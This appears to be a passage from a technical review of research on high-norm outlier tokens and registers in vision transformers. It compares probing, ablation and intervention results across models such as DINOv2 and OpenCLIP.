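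| Prediction | Ordinary patch | Outlier | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position, correct | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Patch pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category, correct | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model, correct | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model, correct | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Outlier tokens hold less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens do, although their advantage on ImageNet is small. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their details, and use the space to store and retrieve information about the whole image.

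This explanation covers where outliers appear, what they contain, what produces them and what they do for the network. The measurements covered only location and content. The cause and function were inferred, because a probe can detect information in a vector that the network may not use.

If the network uses some patches for storage, giving it separate storage should free those patches. Darcet and colleagues therefore trained models with a few extra vectors, called registers, which start from learned values, pass through all the layers and are not part of the output. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and the registers had the large norms instead. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but they chose to use four.

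Adding registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that finds objects without labels improved much more with DINOv2, from 35.3% to 55.4% correct on PASCAL VOC 2007, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Registers did what the storage explanation predicts, but they might do the same if the network only needed somewhere to put large values, whatever those values contained.

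### Nearly the same vector in every image

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, disputed the claim about content, concluding that outliers contain almost no information about the image. In 500 photographs, the outliers of the largest DINOv2 had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for other patches. Outliers in the same image pointed in almost the same direction, 3.1 degrees apart on average, while patches in general were 72.8 degrees apart. The average outlier directions differed by only 5.5 degrees between images.

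Wang and colleagues also predicted the outliers' direction from the network's weights alone. Multiplying a vector repeatedly by the same matrix turns it towards one direction and can make it much longer. For example, if a matrix multiplies the first entry by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged, ten steps turn (1, 1) into about (57.7, 1) and (1, −2) into about (57.7, −2). They approximated each layer by a matrix and multiplied the matrices together. After layer 20, the direction that the product stretches most was very close to the real outliers' direction. Limiting how strongly the layers could stretch their inputs reduced the outliers, which supports this account of the direction. But the same weights apply to every patch, so they alone can't explain why one patch becomes an outlier and its neighbour does not.

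Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, showed how the angle measurements and the probe results can be compatible. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few extreme entries produced nearly all of that similarity. For example, the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but a probe could easily tell them apart by their second and third entries. The normalisation step before attention scales the extreme entries down, so later layers can use the small ones too. A tiny angle between outliers is therefore weak evidence that they contain no information about the image.

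### The neurons that produce the outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for where in the network the large norms arise. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP for 1,000 photographs. This norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and only after that did the class token attend strongly to the outliers. In this MLP, fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations at the strongest outlier.

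The team then searched for such neurons automatically. For each image, they found the patches with a norm above 75 and averaged every neuron's activation over those patches. They then averaged these values over all images and kept the ten neurons in layer 5 or earlier with the highest averages. For the large version of DINOv2, where the outliers appear at layer 17, they used a threshold of 150 and kept 45 neurons. They call these register neurons.

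High activation at outliers is only a correlation, so to test for causation, the researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch. Doing this to the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. This is strong evidence that the register neurons determine where outliers form in these two models.

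Jiang and colleagues next added one extra vector of zeros to the input and moved the large activations there, without retraining the model. The table shows the results for the large DINOv2 model.

| Measure | Original | Trained registers | Added vector, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation, mean IoU | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth estimation, error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
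| Objects found, VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

The added vector gave nearly all the benefit of trained registers. In OpenCLIP, it cleaned up the attention maps but hardly changed object discovery, which trained registers had also failed to improve.

Another experiment tested whether outliers lose their local information. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph of an object with a misleading word written on it. The word caused a misclassification in 50.5% of about 1,000 such photographs. Moving the outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%). A probe can miss information that the network still uses, so this intervention is better evidence that outlier patches lose their local information.

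The method could also help explain an unexpected high score. If the vase unit peaks on a bare wall, a researcher can move the large activations to another patch and compute the scores again. If the peak moves too, it doesn't come from anything visible on the wall. It could still reflect flowers elsewhere in the picture, since an outlier can hold information about the whole image. To check this, the researcher would also have to edit out the flowers. If the peak stays, attention may have carried information to the wall patch, as it does for some SAE features that score high away from their cause.

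Register neurons only partly explain the unusually large activations. Jiang and colleagues did not establish why training produces these neurons or why they respond to redundant patches, and they did not examine what attention layers and position vectors contribute.

### The 2026 reassessment

Darcet and colleagues used "artefact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. Baxevanakis and colleagues distinguish high-norm patches, which have unusually long output vectors, from high-attention patches, which receive an unusually large share of the class token's attention. Either can appear as an artefact, a bright spot in a map. The two kinds of patches nearly coincide in the largest DINOv2 model, but in DINOv2-large, a smaller model, a patch can dominate the attention map without standing out in the map of norms.

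Part of this mismatch may arise because they measured the norm at the output of the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norms in this model drop there, so they identified outliers one layer earlier, in the vectors that the last layer's attention acts on. In language models, however, large activations and excess attention do seem to be separable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the two stop occurring together when the normalisation steps are placed differently.

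Model size doesn't determine whether outliers appear either. OpenCLIP-B has larger norms than the much bigger OpenCLIP-H. Baxevanakis and colleagues also repeated the probing experiments on six models, including two that process images at several resolutions, Swin-S and PVT-b2. Each cell gives the result for ordinary patches, then for patches with the top 2% of norms.

| Model | Position, correct | Pixel error | ImageNet category, correct |
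|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 45.5%, 7.6% | 337, 926 | 50.0%, 68.3% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1%, 19.2% | 383, 522 | 55.6%, 57.0% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5%, 7.1% | 801, 1,506 | 69.2%, 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8%, 8.2% | 573, 984 | 59.2%, 69.5% |
| Swin-S | 19.4%, 13.4% | 3,945, 3,687 | 74.1%, 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8%, 100% | 3,826, 5,132 | 69.3%, 63.5% |

The original findings hold in the largest DINOv2. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, outliers also hold less pixel detail and more information about the category. The figures hardly support Baxevanakis and colleagues' conclusion that these outliers hold less information about position too. The difference in DeiT3-M is under half a point, and position predictions from OpenCLIP-B's outliers are correct slightly more often, although the wrong ones are further off. Swin-S and PVT-b2 divide the information differently, and in PVT-b2 the outliers are less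 useful for identifying the category.

The probe's 100% accuracy on PVT-b2 may only reflect where the model's longest vectors occur. The model's output has 49 positions, so the top 2% amounts to about one patch per image. If that patch is always in the same place, a probe can be right every time by naming that place, whatever the vector contains. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest instead that the longest vectors preserve the image's layout.

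The location of outliers also varied between architectures. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, they appeared on patches that resemble their neighbours, as in the largest DINOv2. This tendency was weak in Swin-S and absent in PVT-b2. The team also followed the norms through the layers of the large DINOv2, where artefacts appeared, faded for a few layers and then returned. They found no pattern common to the query, key and content vectors of the four models they compared, and they regard the source of the large norms as an open question. Register neurons partly explain the large norms in two models, but not in the other architectures.

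Background patches can also score high without having large norms. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured the cosine between each patch vector and the class token, which ignores length, and checked whether the best-matching patch was inside the box around the main object. The patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images for an ordinary vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a convolutional network. The transformer's percentage was low from the start of training, whereas Darcet and colleagues saw large norms only later.

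Shi and colleagues therefore consider large norms a late symptom of networks using background patches to represent the whole image. When they changed how the class token combines the patches, the figure rose to 55.1% and the large norms disappeared. This is consistent with a common cause, although the change could have affected the figure and the norms separately. If they are right, someone tracing a spike can't rule out this kind of processing by checking only the patch's norm.

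### Does the network need what the outliers contain?

Researchers often test a component's function by setting it to zero and seeing what gets worse. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero instead of moving their activations, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. The network evidently depends on having the large values somewhere, but the drop doesn't show that it uses any information in them.

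In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) separated the two possibilities by replacing the registers after every layer with zeros, with their average over 5,000 images, with random noise of similar size, or with the registers of other images. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, then mean IoU for segmentation, for small models.

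| Registers | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3, 71.3 | 62.0, 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4, 61.7 | 25.4, 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0, 71.6 | 62.1, 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0, 71.5 | 62.0, 78.6 |
| From other images | 67.8, 71.2 | 62.0, 78.6 |

Only replacing the registers with zeros seriously hurt performance, probably because later layers never receive all-zero registers in normal use. Replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of guessing, so the test can detect when a vector's content matters. Probes can predict the image's category from individual registers, but these models don't need that information for the tasks tested.

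Results that rely on switching features off also need caution. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on register tokens and on high-norm patch tokens, or outliers, in small DINOv2 models. Switching off the five most active register features reduced the similarity of the network's output to the original by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features. They conclude that register features matter about 150 times more, and that outliers mainly carry texture. But switching off the five least active register features reduced similarity by 47.05%, so the choice of register features hardly mattered. They also defined outliers as the top 2.37% of norms in a model that has no distinct outliers, so the finding about texture may not apply to real ones.

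Parodi and colleagues tested only small and base models, and larger ones seem to use registers differently. Lappe and Giese restricted the last attention layer to either patches or registers and compared the resulting class tokens with the normal ones. In the small and base models, patches alone reproduced the normal relations between images almost perfectly. In the largest model, registers alone reproduced them better than patches alone. For one photograph, the attention map over the patches looked clean, but the output computed from those patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the map showed almost nothing about how the network had produced the full output.

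This suggests that the largest model does use information about the image in its registers, which is consistent with the storage explanation. Replacing that model's registers with those from other images would test this more directly. Even a clear result would apply only to registers, and the role of the original outliers in models trained without registers would remain an inference.
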